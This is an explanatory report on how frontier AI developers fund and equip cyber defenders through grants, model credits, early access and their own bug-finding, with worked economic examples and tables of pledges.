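# How frontier AI developers fund and equip cyber defenders: grants, model credits, early access and bug-finding

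## How software flaws are found, fixed and paid for

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They support defenders, the people who work to keep intruders out of computer systems. A defender may work on a bank's security team or look after a code library as a volunteer. Developers give defenders cash, free or discounted use of models, and early access to strong models, and they also search for software flaws themselves. Most of this support began in 2026, as models became much better at finding flaws.

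This section is about vulnerabilities. CNCF's *Handling vulnerability reports recipe card* (2026), a short guide for software projects, defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can use to compromise confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (whether the data stay correct) or availability (whether the system keeps running). A login form that lets in anyone who leaves the password blank is a vulnerability, while a button in the wrong colour is only a bug.

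### The life of a flaw

Pixread is a fictional library that opens image files. It is open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change its code, and thousands of websites use it to shrink the photographs that visitors upload. Two maintainers, who both have other jobs, decide which changes go in. Eight years ago one of them wrote a line that reads a picture's size from the file and copies that many bytes into memory, without checking that the program has set aside enough room. If the file gives a false size, the extra bytes overwrite other data in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can make the server run the attacker's instructions. The altered image file is an exploit, meaning an input or piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Until the maintainers learn of the flaw, it is a zero-day, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) defines as a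 flaw previously unknown to the software's developers.

A researcher at a security firm finds the flawed line of code. The firm pays for the researcher's hours, perhaps because a client runs Pixread. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, draws on experience with curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, to list the older ways of finding flaws: people reading code, programs that analyse code, fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until it breaks) and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report a flaw). The researcher could also choose not to report the flaw. *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written under OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source security, acknowledges that there are incentives not to report, sometimes including cash.

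So far the researcher has only a finding, or suspected vulnerability. Triage is the work of checking whether a finding is real, new and serious. The researcher does it first, by building a picture that crashes Pixread, and then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, who have to repeat the check because they cannot take a stranger's word. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind the PHP programming language, lists four questions for this stage: what the weakness is, who can trigger it and from where, what an attacker would gain, and which versions are affected. The guide also warns maintainers never to run a sample exploit on their own machine, because it holds the keys they use to publish software to everyone else. So one of Pixread's maintainers spends an unpaid Saturday setting up a disposable virtual machine and has seen the crash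 by evening.

Both sides then practise coordinated disclosure, keeping the details private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves. They also agree on a deadline. OpenSSF's guide shows that deadlines vary. A mailing list for operating-system distributors allows at most 14 days, the coordination centre CERT/CC publishes after 45 days even if no fix exists, and Google allows 90 days, the longest common default. Longer secrecy gives attackers more time to find the same flaw while users remain unaware of it, and OpenSSF observes that without a deadline many suppliers have left their users exposed.

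The patch, the code change that removes the vulnerability, takes an hour. Pixread now checks the size before it copies anything. The work around the patch takes longer. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers to write a test that fails on the old code, look for the same mistake elsewhere, and decide which older versions also get the fix. They do all this in a private copy because a public change with an accurate title would reveal the flaw. Stenberg similarly reports that at curl, assessing a report takes hours to days and the fix is usually quick.

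Fixing a flaw is not always quick. On 21 October 2026 PHP's maintainers released patches for two critical vulnerabilities. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in one of them, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP would later use as if it were sound. That flaw's history goes back to an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix then stalled and restarted for months. Every candidate repair risked breaking something else, nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to run code, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy.

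Pixread's maintainers publish on a Tuesday, early in the week, when people are at work. They release the new version, then an advisory that describes the flaw and gives the version users should move to. They also request a CVE number, which is free and identifies the flaw in the public catalogue of confirmed vulnerabilities. The advisory should follow the release within minutes or hours, since anyone can compare the new code with the old and see what changed. Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that most attackers can now use AI to build a working exploit in under an hour.

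A patch protects a website only once somebody installs it. CERT/CC calls whoever does this the deployer, who also bears the cost. HYVOR's *Incident Log* (2026) records how the small software company handled the PHP release, which came out at 14:00. Its engineers heard of the release at 15:40 and switched off image uploads as a stopgap. They had to wait until 17:47 for a supplier to rebuild its package around the patched PHP, and they finished upgrading at 18:28. That response is close to the best that can be expected. Many sites have nobody watching for patches, and some will run old copies of Pixread for years.

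### Why the work is short of money

Suppose that 20,000 firms use Pixread and that the flaw would cost each of them $500 in expected damage. The fix is then worth $10 million to the firms together. If the maintainers' labour would cost $10,000 at a consultant's rate, the fix is worth a thousand times its cost. But no firm has a reason to pay for it alone, because it would spend $10,000 to save $500. Nor can the maintainers charge for the fix, because an open-source patch is free to all, including firms that gave nothing.

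If *n* users each gain *b* from a fix that costs *c*, the fix is worth making when *nb* is greater than *c*, but a single user will pay for it only if *b* is greater than *c*. Fixes that meet the first condition but not the second wait for a volunteer or a donor. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and they call leaving the cost to others free riding. A very large user may gain more than *c* on its own and will then pay regardless of who else benefits, which is presumably why big technology companies fund some libraries and neglect others.

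PHP fits the description. By common estimates, about 70 percent of websites run on it, and *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the people who handle its security as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. Daubois appealed to businesses for sponsorship one week before the October emergency. Two days after it, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argued that corporations should contribute both money and people. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern. Daubois and the Linux Foundation both raise money for open source, so their claims warrant some skepticism. The stalled PHP repair is stronger evidence, because the audit had found the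 problem but too few people with the right knowledge had time to decide on a fix.

AI has made software flaws easier to find but not easier to triage. curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026, after a run of AI-written reports about functions that did not exist. Later reports were mostly competent but still a burden to review. According to Stenberg, better reports take longer to assess, people running the same tools send duplicates, and few reports include a fix. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a similar complaint about AI coding tools in general, made by writers for the Association for Computing Machinery. One remedy is for whoever runs the model to do the first triage too. GitHub and Microsoft tried this in a pilot and cut thousands of raw findings down to 99 checked private reports for six projects, as described in *Maintainers don't need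 more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

Free riding explains less about why patches go uninstalled, because whoever installs the Pixread patch gets the benefit and has no one else to leave the work to. A more common problem is that owners do not know what they are running. Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify told Greig that many organisations learn of a forgotten PHP server only when an attacker finds it.

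### The same skill on both sides

AI companies in particular have reason to be involved because their models' ability to find flaws is dual-use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. If a maintainer and an attacker each ask a capable model where Pixread's code fails to check a size, it will return the same line to both. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that malicious actors already use the capabilities that help defenders, and Anthropic cites the same reason for giving its strongest model to defenders first.

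Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), for example, quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that the PHP flaws had been in the code for decades. Proving that an attacker could use them took a chain of steps close to the limit of human ability, and frontier models made this easier. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and Wiz found both independently, according to the October account in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Finding a flaw that someone else has already found is called rediscovery, and if two friendly firms can do it, a hostile one may too. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out.

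An attacker has an advantage over equally skilled defenders because the attacker needs only one exploit and one unpatched server, while Pixread's defenders need a fix that breaks nothing and then have to get it installed on thousands of separate servers. When OpenAI opened its first grant fund for defenders, it cited the old saying that an attacker has to be right only once, and answered that defenders have the advantage of coordination. Coordination does help defenders, but it takes weeks and can fail. The companies that worked on the PHP flaws tried to keep them quiet until the patches were ready, and Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, judges that they almost succeeded. According to HYVOR, people began discussing the flaws on internet forums the day before the release.

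Frontier developers are the only donors that can give defenders lead time, because they decide who gets a new model first. Lead time is a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers cannot yet match.

### Four kinds of support

A project can spend cash on whatever it lacks, which is usually somebody's time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, including Alpha-Omega, a grant-maker under the Linux Foundation. Such money can pay for staff. The PHP Foundation (2026), for example, announced an Alpha-Omega grant for a new security team, whose lead has a full-time post for six months, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*.

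Model credits are an allowance of free model use, valued at the developer's list price. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits alongside its $4 million in cash. Credits can pay for a search of Pixread's code or a draft of the patch, but they cannot pay the maintainer for working that Saturday.

Early access lets defenders use a model before the public can. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations without making it generally available. Trusted access is a standing arrangement in which a developer checks users' identities and intentions before giving them stronger or less restricted models. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* is one such scheme.

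Finally, an AI developer can look for flaws itself. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a joint effort with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which models search open-source code, engineers review the findings, and the team helps write patches.

Programmes often mix these kinds of support, and the announced total may include little or no cash. In Pixread's case, credits, access and developer-run searches would all have sped up discovery, which was already the cheapest step. Cash could have paid for the triage. Installing fixes gets the least support, though OpenAI's pledge of September 2026 includes training and technical help for water utilities, local governments and others who have to install them.

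### Timeline

- 2023: OpenAI opens its Cybersecurity Grant Program, a $1 million fund that gives out credits or cash in steps of $10,000.
- 5 February 2026: OpenAI introduces trusted access and commits $10 million in credits, according to an update note in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which combines cash, credits and early access to Claude Mythos Preview.
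- 16 April 2026: OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first organisations in its trusted access scheme.
- May 2026: OpenAI unveils Daybreak, which puts its models to work for approved defenders, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* recounts.
- 22 June 2026: OpenAI starts Patch the Planet.
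- August 2026: OpenAI splits Daybreak into a Blue tier for common defensive work and a Red tier with specialised cyber models.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) pledges $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which the company wants defenders to use within six months.

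## Cash grants for security work

A cash grant, unlike model credits, can pay for a person's time. If Pixread's two maintainers used credits to have a model read all of their code overnight, they might have forty findings in the morning. Cash would let one of them take unpaid leave from their day job to review the findings.

Even a company with ample use of its own models runs short of people to review what they find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of searching produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the company's staff had reviewed about 6,000. The projects that receive such reports have far fewer staff. According to Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the web, now gets about 70 security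 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. A model can do some of the sorting, but somebody who knows the code still has to decide what to change.

### OpenAI's grant programme

In 2023, OpenAI set aside $1 million for grants, payable in cash or credits, which was enough for a hundred grants of the smallest size, $10,000. It turned away offensive-security projects (work on breaking into systems), preferred practical tools, and asked applicants to plan how to share their results publicly. Its suggested projects included automatic patching and moving old code into memory-safe languages. Such languages would stop a mistake like Pixread's from overwriting other data.

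OpenAI had received more than 600 applications by June 2024, when its *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) described eight of the funded projects. Three of them protect AI systems themselves. A group at Berkeley worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A group at Dartmouth worked on stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. The company Mithril Security built a way to send data to an AI provider without the provider's administrators seeing it. This work benefits both the users of AI products and OpenAI, which sells them.

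Other grantees did work closer to everyday defence. The company Coguard looked for badly configured software, a lab at Santa Cruz studied AI agents that respond to intruders, and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro trained journalists, students and investigators. Only the Boston University project aimed to repair flaws in code. A team at MIT explored how models could automate red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test it. This seems slightly at odds with the ban on offensive projects, although defenders do hire people for red-teaming.

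OpenAI reported in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that by March 2025 it had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3% of the applications. Neither of OpenAI's two reviews gives the total paid out or the split between money and credits. If the 28 projects had used the whole $1 million, the average grant would have been about $36,000, some of it possibly in credits. That might pay a graduate researcher for part of a year.

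The programme has since moved away from cash. In March 2025 OpenAI made software patching a priority and added microgrants, which consist entirely of credits. The $10 million it added in February 2026 is also all credits, and OpenAI says the first recipients included the security companies Socket and Semgrep. Cash may still be available, since OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* still lets applicants request either a full research grant or only credits. Applicants must also accept that OpenAI may develop or fund the same idea on its own.

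### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, backed a larger fund for research. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* also lists philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Together the companies and donors put in a little over $10 million. The Forum gives only the joint total, so it is unclear how much came from the developers.

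An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. This mattered because the grants pay for independent study of the donors' models, and applicants might fear that criticism would cost them money. The fund's terms promised that it would not. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management directly. The promise of independence may well survive the change, but the developers founded the Forum.

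The fund has made two rounds of grants. For the first, in April 2024, Meridian invited selected researchers to work on methods for testing frontier models, including benchmarks and red-teaming. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* does not give the grant amounts. The second round began in late 2024 with open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, which drew over 100 proposals. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, who shared more than $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each.

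Judging by their titles, three of the 11 projects are about cybersecurity:

- Morgan State University compares how people perform security work with and without AI tools.
- Nemesys Insights is building a benchmark and running a human study on what appear to be industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and power grids.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign evaluates the cyber risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.

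The others cover a wider range of topics. Caltech, Faculty AI and SecureBio work on biological or other large-scale harm, and FutureHouse works on benchmarks for AI-designed experiments. Apollo Research is building monitors for scheming agents, the Institute for Decentralized AI and the University of Toronto study multi-agent systems, and FAR.AI is measuring a gap between safety and adversaries in language models.

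The cybersecurity call, AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), limited each project to $600,000 and one year. If that limit held for all three cybersecurity projects, they received at most $1.8 million in total. Under the first heading, "Realistic evaluations of AI cyberoffense", the fund asked for tests of whether models can find and exploit new flaws, automate a long chain of attack steps, and adapt existing exploits. It also asked for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps by comparing people who work with it to people who work without it. Two further headings covered deception of humans, such as phishing, and forecasts of how AI will change the number and cost of attacks. The call mentions that models may increase the number of competent defenders, and the fund asked how well models defend against phishing as well as how well they carry it out. However, the listed research needs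 did not include fixing software.

It seems more accurate to class the fund as research into the danger than as support for defenders, and to leave its $10 million out of any total for defence. The results go first to the developers, who need such tests for their own release decisions, and they don't make any server safer until somebody acts on them. Pixread's maintainers would receive none of the money and would probably never hear of the research. The research could still help defenders indirectly. A developer that wants to give them a model early has to know how much the model would help an attacker, and a test by outsiders is more believable than the developer's own. A good uplift study might also help a security team decide which tools to buy.

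The Forum says the rest of the fund will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. It has not said how much remains, but the amount should be less than about $5 million because the fund also paid for the first round and the running costs.

### Gifts to open-source bodies

Money for maintaining software itself came mostly in 2026, through a few nonprofits. On 17 March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the largest gift, a joint $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. This was a big increase for Alpha-Omega, which had granted a little over $20 million since its founding.

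Those seven names belong to five companies, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS lists only the five and says it gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total, so the companies probably gave equal shares. Three weeks later, as part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported $4 million in donations, of which $2.5 million had gone to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation. The amount, recipients and route all match Anthropic's apparent share of the March gift, so this is probably the same money announced twice, although neither side has confirmed it. If so, the only new cash in the April announcement was the $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation.

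Apache supports hundreds of open-source projects, including a widely used web server. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) plans to spend the gift on build systems, security processes, project services and community support, so only part of it is for security in the narrow sense. In an earlier gift, in January 2026, Anthropic promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python language. The emphasis is on security, including protection for the index from which programmers download Python packages, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the money also supports the foundation's core work on the language and its community. Foundations tend to prefer gifts like these because they have to cover running costs such as servers, but outsiders can't tell how much of the money went on security.

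OpenAI has also put $160,000 into sponsorships for maintainers. The sum is small, but it goes to the people who decide on fixes. Other schemes are called funds but provide only credits. OpenAI's *Codex open source fund* gives projects up to $25,000 each in credits, and the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is all credits.

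Google has given cash through shared funds. It contributed to the March gift and the AI Safety Fund, and it was one of Alpha-Omega's first backers, with Microsoft and AWS, four years before the March gift. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more to give. *Update on the People-First AI Fund* restates the Foundation's commitment to invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. This is separate from the $1 billion in subsidised model access that OpenAI pledged in September. Resilience could include cyber defence, but the Foundation doesn't break down the total by programme, and its first $40.5 million from the People-First fund went to community organisations.

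| Grant | Date | Pledged | Known to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program, original fund | 2023 | $1 million in cash or credits | 28 projects by March 2025; sum unpublished |
| AI Safety Fund (research, all topics) | October 2023 | Just over $10 million, including philanthropic money | More than $5 million in the second round; first round unpublished |
| Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation | January 2026 | $1.5 million over two years | Unpublished |
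| Five companies to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | March 2026 | $12.5 million | Unpublished; part of it pays for security engineers |
| Anthropic to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | April 2026 | $2.5 million, probably its share of the March gift | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic to the Apache Software Foundation | April 2026 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| OpenAI sponsorships for maintainers | Undated | $160,000 | Unpublished |

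The gifts to open-source bodies and maintainers add up to about $15.7 million, or $18.2 million if Anthropic's April donation was separate from the joint gift. Both totals include contributions from AWS and Microsoft.

### What the money has bought

Alpha-Omega's accounts show most clearly what work such grants pay for. In 2025, before the joint gift, it paid out over $7 million. Half paid for security engineers at large open-source foundations, according to Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*. Another $1.25 million paid for more than 60 audits, at around $20,000 each, and $1.75 million went to strengthening package registries, the sites from which programmers download other people's code. AWS says the 2025 grants led to fixes for two high-severity flaws in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, among other results.

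Since May 2026 Alpha-Omega has spent on people in a more organised way. Its *SEIRs* describes 26 "security engineers in residence" across 11 ecosystems, each a programming language or platform and the projects around it. They include the PHP security team and Jacob Finkelman, whom the Rust Foundation hired full-time for six months with part of the $12.5 million. The foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* describes the job as searching Rust and its most-used packages for flaws, discarding false findings before they reach a maintainer, and helping write fixes for the real ones. If Pixread belonged to one of these ecosystems, an AI developer's cash would most likely reach it as a paid engineer's time. The maintainers would get no money, but the engineer might take over their Saturday's work.

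Alpha-Omega estimates that the engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or about 11 a week for each engineer, which is plausible. However, it projected the total from two-week surveys, and the total counts a false alarm dismissed in ten minutes the same as a flaw that took a month to repair.

The evidence from Drupal, a system for building websites, is firmer. Alpha-Omega says Drupal published 256 advisories in the five months from June 2026, more than in the previous 30 months combined, so the monthly rate rose at least sixfold. Part of the rise had nothing to do with grants, because AI tools were finding more flaws everywhere. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that the public catalogue had 88,601 new CVEs by 29 October, 125 percent more than a year before. Drupal's increase was much steeper. An advisory normally comes with a fixed version,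 so Drupal's team probably did release many fixes, and Alpha-Omega says the funded engineers helped the volunteers handle the surge. Nobody knows how many of the 256 advisories the volunteers would have managed alone. Comparing Drupal with a similar project that had no grant would help estimate that.

The Erlang and Elixir languages show why a rising count is weak evidence by itself. Their monthly CVEs rose from one in January to 80 in August, but the programme only began in May. Some of that growth must reflect how much people were searching for and finding flaws, regardless of who paid them. There is less evidence about the older research grants. In its reviews, OpenAI mentions outputs such as Mithril's published code and Bernadett-Shapiro's training kit, but doesn't count flaws fixed or attacks prevented.

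Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in the Linux Foundation's own announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", and praised OpenSSF for having the resources to help maintainers with triage. Money cannot quickly produce people who understand an old and complicated program, as the stalled PHP repair showed. Finkelman, for example, had worked on Cargo, Rust's package manager, since 2018. Hiring an existing expert like him is valuable because it gets more hours of his work, but the supply of such experts is limited.

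The grants are also small relative to the number of projects they are meant to help. Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use AI security tools before attackers have the same capabilities. Divided evenly, the $12.5 million joint gift would provide at most $1,250 per project, less than the 2025 price of one audit. Sharing engineers across an ecosystem is the sensible response, but their salaries must be paid every year. Assuming each engineer costs $200,000 a year, 26 working full-time would cost $5.2 million a year, and the entire gift would fund them for less than two and a half years. Alpha-Omega has renewed the first six-month engagements once, extending them to about May 2027.

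## Model credits and subsidised services

Developers have promised far more in credits than in cash. OpenAI pledged $10 million in credits in early 2026, Anthropic $100 million in April and OpenAI another $1 billion in September. The total of $1.11 billion is about seventy times the $15.7 million in cash that companies have pledged to open-source bodies and maintainers. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the value of credits could mean their list price, the developer's cost of running the model, the price the recipient would have paid, or the value of the security that results, and these amounts can differ widely.

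### What a dollar of credits is worth

Developers announce the value of their credits at list price. They charge for model use by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic set the price of Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written, so $500 of credits would let the model read 15 million tokens and write one million. The developer chooses this price, and if nobody else sells an equal model, there is no market price to compare it with. If Anthropic had charged half as much, the same amount of scanning would have counted as a $50 million gift instead of a $100 million one.

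Running the model costs the developer less than the list price, but outsiders can only estimate how much less. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents of spending per dollar of sales. That spending covers more than serving customers, so serving alone must cost less. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* takes the 85% from the company's stock-market filing. If that is the margin on serving customers, serving costs 15 cents per dollar of sales. So $100 million of fully used credits would cost Anthropic somewhere between $15 million and $58 million. The cost rises when computing is scarce, because a free scan may then displace a paying customer's work. Anthropic seems to have been short of computing that quarter, when it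 turned to $5 billion of higher-cost, short-term capacity.

Recipients differ in what they would have paid without credits. A large bank that would have bought the scans anyway saves the full list price, so the credits are as good as cash, but its systems end up no safer than they would have been. A small water utility with no budget would have paid nothing, so credits save it no money, but every flaw it fixes with them would otherwise have gone unfixed.

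The security gained has no fixed relation to the other three amounts. Reports that nobody opens add no security, however many there are. The fix to Pixread was worth $10 million to its users, so ten fixes like it would be worth the full list price of a $100 million pledge.

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 organisations $100,000 of credits each, or $100 million in total, and running the model costs the developer 30 cents per dollar of list price. Each finding uses $500 of credits, and a quarter of the findings are real. Staff need four hours on average to check a finding and fix it if it is real. If each finding uses *k* dollars of credits and takes *t* hours of staff time, and staff can spare *H* hours, a recipient can make use of at most *kH/t* dollars of credits. Any further spending produces findings that staff have no time to check.

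A well-staffed firm can spare the 800 hours that its 200 findings require, but it would have bought three-quarters of the scanning with its own money. A water utility would have bought none, but it has one engineer, who can spare only five hours a week for six months, or 130 hours. The utility therefore has time for 32 findings, which use $16,000 of its credits, and the other $84,000 does not help it.

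| | 1,000 well-staffed firms | 1,000 water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Credits pledged, at list price | $100 million | $100 million |
| Credits put to use, at list price | $100 million | $16 million |
| Developer's cost | $30 million | $4.8 million |
| What recipients would have paid | $75 million | Nothing |
| Flaws fixed | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Flaws fixed only because of the credits | 12,500 | 8,000 |

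The utilities leave most of their credits unused, yet each additional fix there costs the developer $600, compared with $2,400 at the firms. This comparison treats all flaws as equally important. If the firms write operating systems, one of their fixes may protect millions of people, and the credits would do more good there. Halving the four hours a utility needs for each finding would double its fixes, whereas doubling its credits would add none. To help organisations like the utilities, a developer should therefore pay for labour or better automatic checking before it increases its pledge of credits.

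### OpenAI's $10 million

OpenAI announced $10 million in credits in February 2026 and again in April, but both announcements refer to the same commitment. It first appears in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), dated 5 February, as an addition to the Cybersecurity Grant Program. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) listed the $10 million programme among the steps it had already taken. Two days later, OpenAI again described the sum as already committed, through the same programme and with nearly the same invitation to apply.

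The credits are for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI therefore selects for skill rather than financial need. The first four recipients were the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Socket, for example, announced a valuation of $1 billion and already used OpenAI's models in its product. *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* (Gooding, 2026) describes a system that checks each new package on the main registries for malicious code. Socket says it caught a malicious package used in the attack on Axios, a JavaScript library, within six minutes of the package's publication.

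Skilled recipients can at least use the credits they get. Semgrep (2026) points out that most security teams already have more findings than they can act on, and a company whose business is sorting findings can spend credits on that problem. Calif later found one of the October PHP flaws with an OpenAI model, though it may not have used grant credits. OpenAI named the four companies but did not give the size of any grant or the amount they had used.

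### Anthropic's "up to $100M"

Anthropic offered its credits to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Recipients could scan both their own products and open-source code.

Anthropic offered Project Glasswing participants up to $100 million in model credits, so it would keep its promise even if they used only $30 million. The credits covered "substantial usage" during the research preview, after which participants would pay the list price. The full amount would average about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 organisations. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that the programme later grew to more than 200 institutional partners, which would reduce the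 average to less than $500,000 if the ceiling stayed the same. Anthropic planned to prioritise essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers in further expansions.

Under the worked example's assumptions, $2 million of credits would produce 4,000 findings that take 16,000 hours to check, or about a year's work for eight people. Apple can easily find that many people, unlike a volunteer project. The credits probably changed little about what the richest partners could afford. Early access was probably worth more to them than the discount, because Anthropic had not put the model on general sale and they couldn't otherwise have bought it.

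Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days on lessons learned and vulnerabilities fixed, but did not promise an account of the credits. In an August 2026 review of what it had given through Glasswing, Anthropic repeated the $4 million figure for cash donations and said it had provided credits to open-source security foundations, but did not say how much. The value of the credits used could be close to $100 million or a small part of it.

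### OpenAI's $1 billion

OpenAI's September pledge is ten times the size of Anthropic's, and its six-month period ends in early March 2027. It is intended first for US organisations with limited security resources: water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Stan (2026) reports in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* that OpenAI opened Daybreak to Ukraine later in September to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying does not guarantee eligibility, funding or access to a model.

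OpenAI describes the $1 billion in one passage as covering subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as subsidised access alone. The second description seems more accurate, because OpenAI's product page, *Daybreak*, advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits", and Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* also describes the sum as credit against OpenAI's own products. The difference matters to the utility in the worked example, which needs staff time far more than tokens.

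Some subsidised services are discounted rather than free. About a week after the pledge, OpenAI offered every verified government body in the United States the Blue tier of Daybreak at half the standard price, and the Red tier at full price. A city that uses $20,000 of Blue pays $10,000. If running the models costs OpenAI 30 cents per dollar of list price, as in the example, it spends $6,000 and makes $4,000 on the sale. If OpenAI counts such discounts towards the billion it pledged, part of the pledge would consist of profitable sales. An earlier offer, made after attacks on American water systems, was more clearly a gift. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help, and it says teams used the support to develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting the water supply.

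Using a billion dollars of credits in six months would be hard. At $500 per finding, the credits would produce two million findings, and checking them at four hours each would occupy about 8,000 people full-time for all six months. Using them all would take more than 60,000 utilities like the one in the example, and Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces when OpenAI made the pledge. The estimate is rough, because defenders can also use Daybreak to watch for suspicious activity, and continuous monitoring could use credits faster while creating less work for people. But high usage would then be weaker evidence that defenders had fixed anything.

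OpenAI plans to supply some of the missing labour. It is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which thousands of American public bodies share news of attacks. The pilot combines access to Daybreak with guided training and hands-on help. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the first group. OpenAI also reported that utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia, which together serve more than half of the US population, attended a meeting about the work. Many of those utilities may never run a scan. OpenAI set a target for using the credits but did not commit to publishing a running total.

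### Free plans for maintainers

Maintainers also have smaller offers, some of which don't require them to manage credits. By April 2026 OpenAI had reached more than 1,000 projects with Codex for Open Source, which includes free security scanning. Maintainers can apply to a similar Anthropic programme, Claude for Open Source. Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund is for organisations that help maintainers, starting with a few large pilot grants. The money can pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways others can copy, or redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working.

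In October 2026 Anthropic added OSS Scanner, a free service that uses the company's strongest models to regularly scan the code of projects that sign up. Each report contains a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and suggested patches (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). If Pixread joined, its maintainers would not have to set up a model, write prompts or track a budget.

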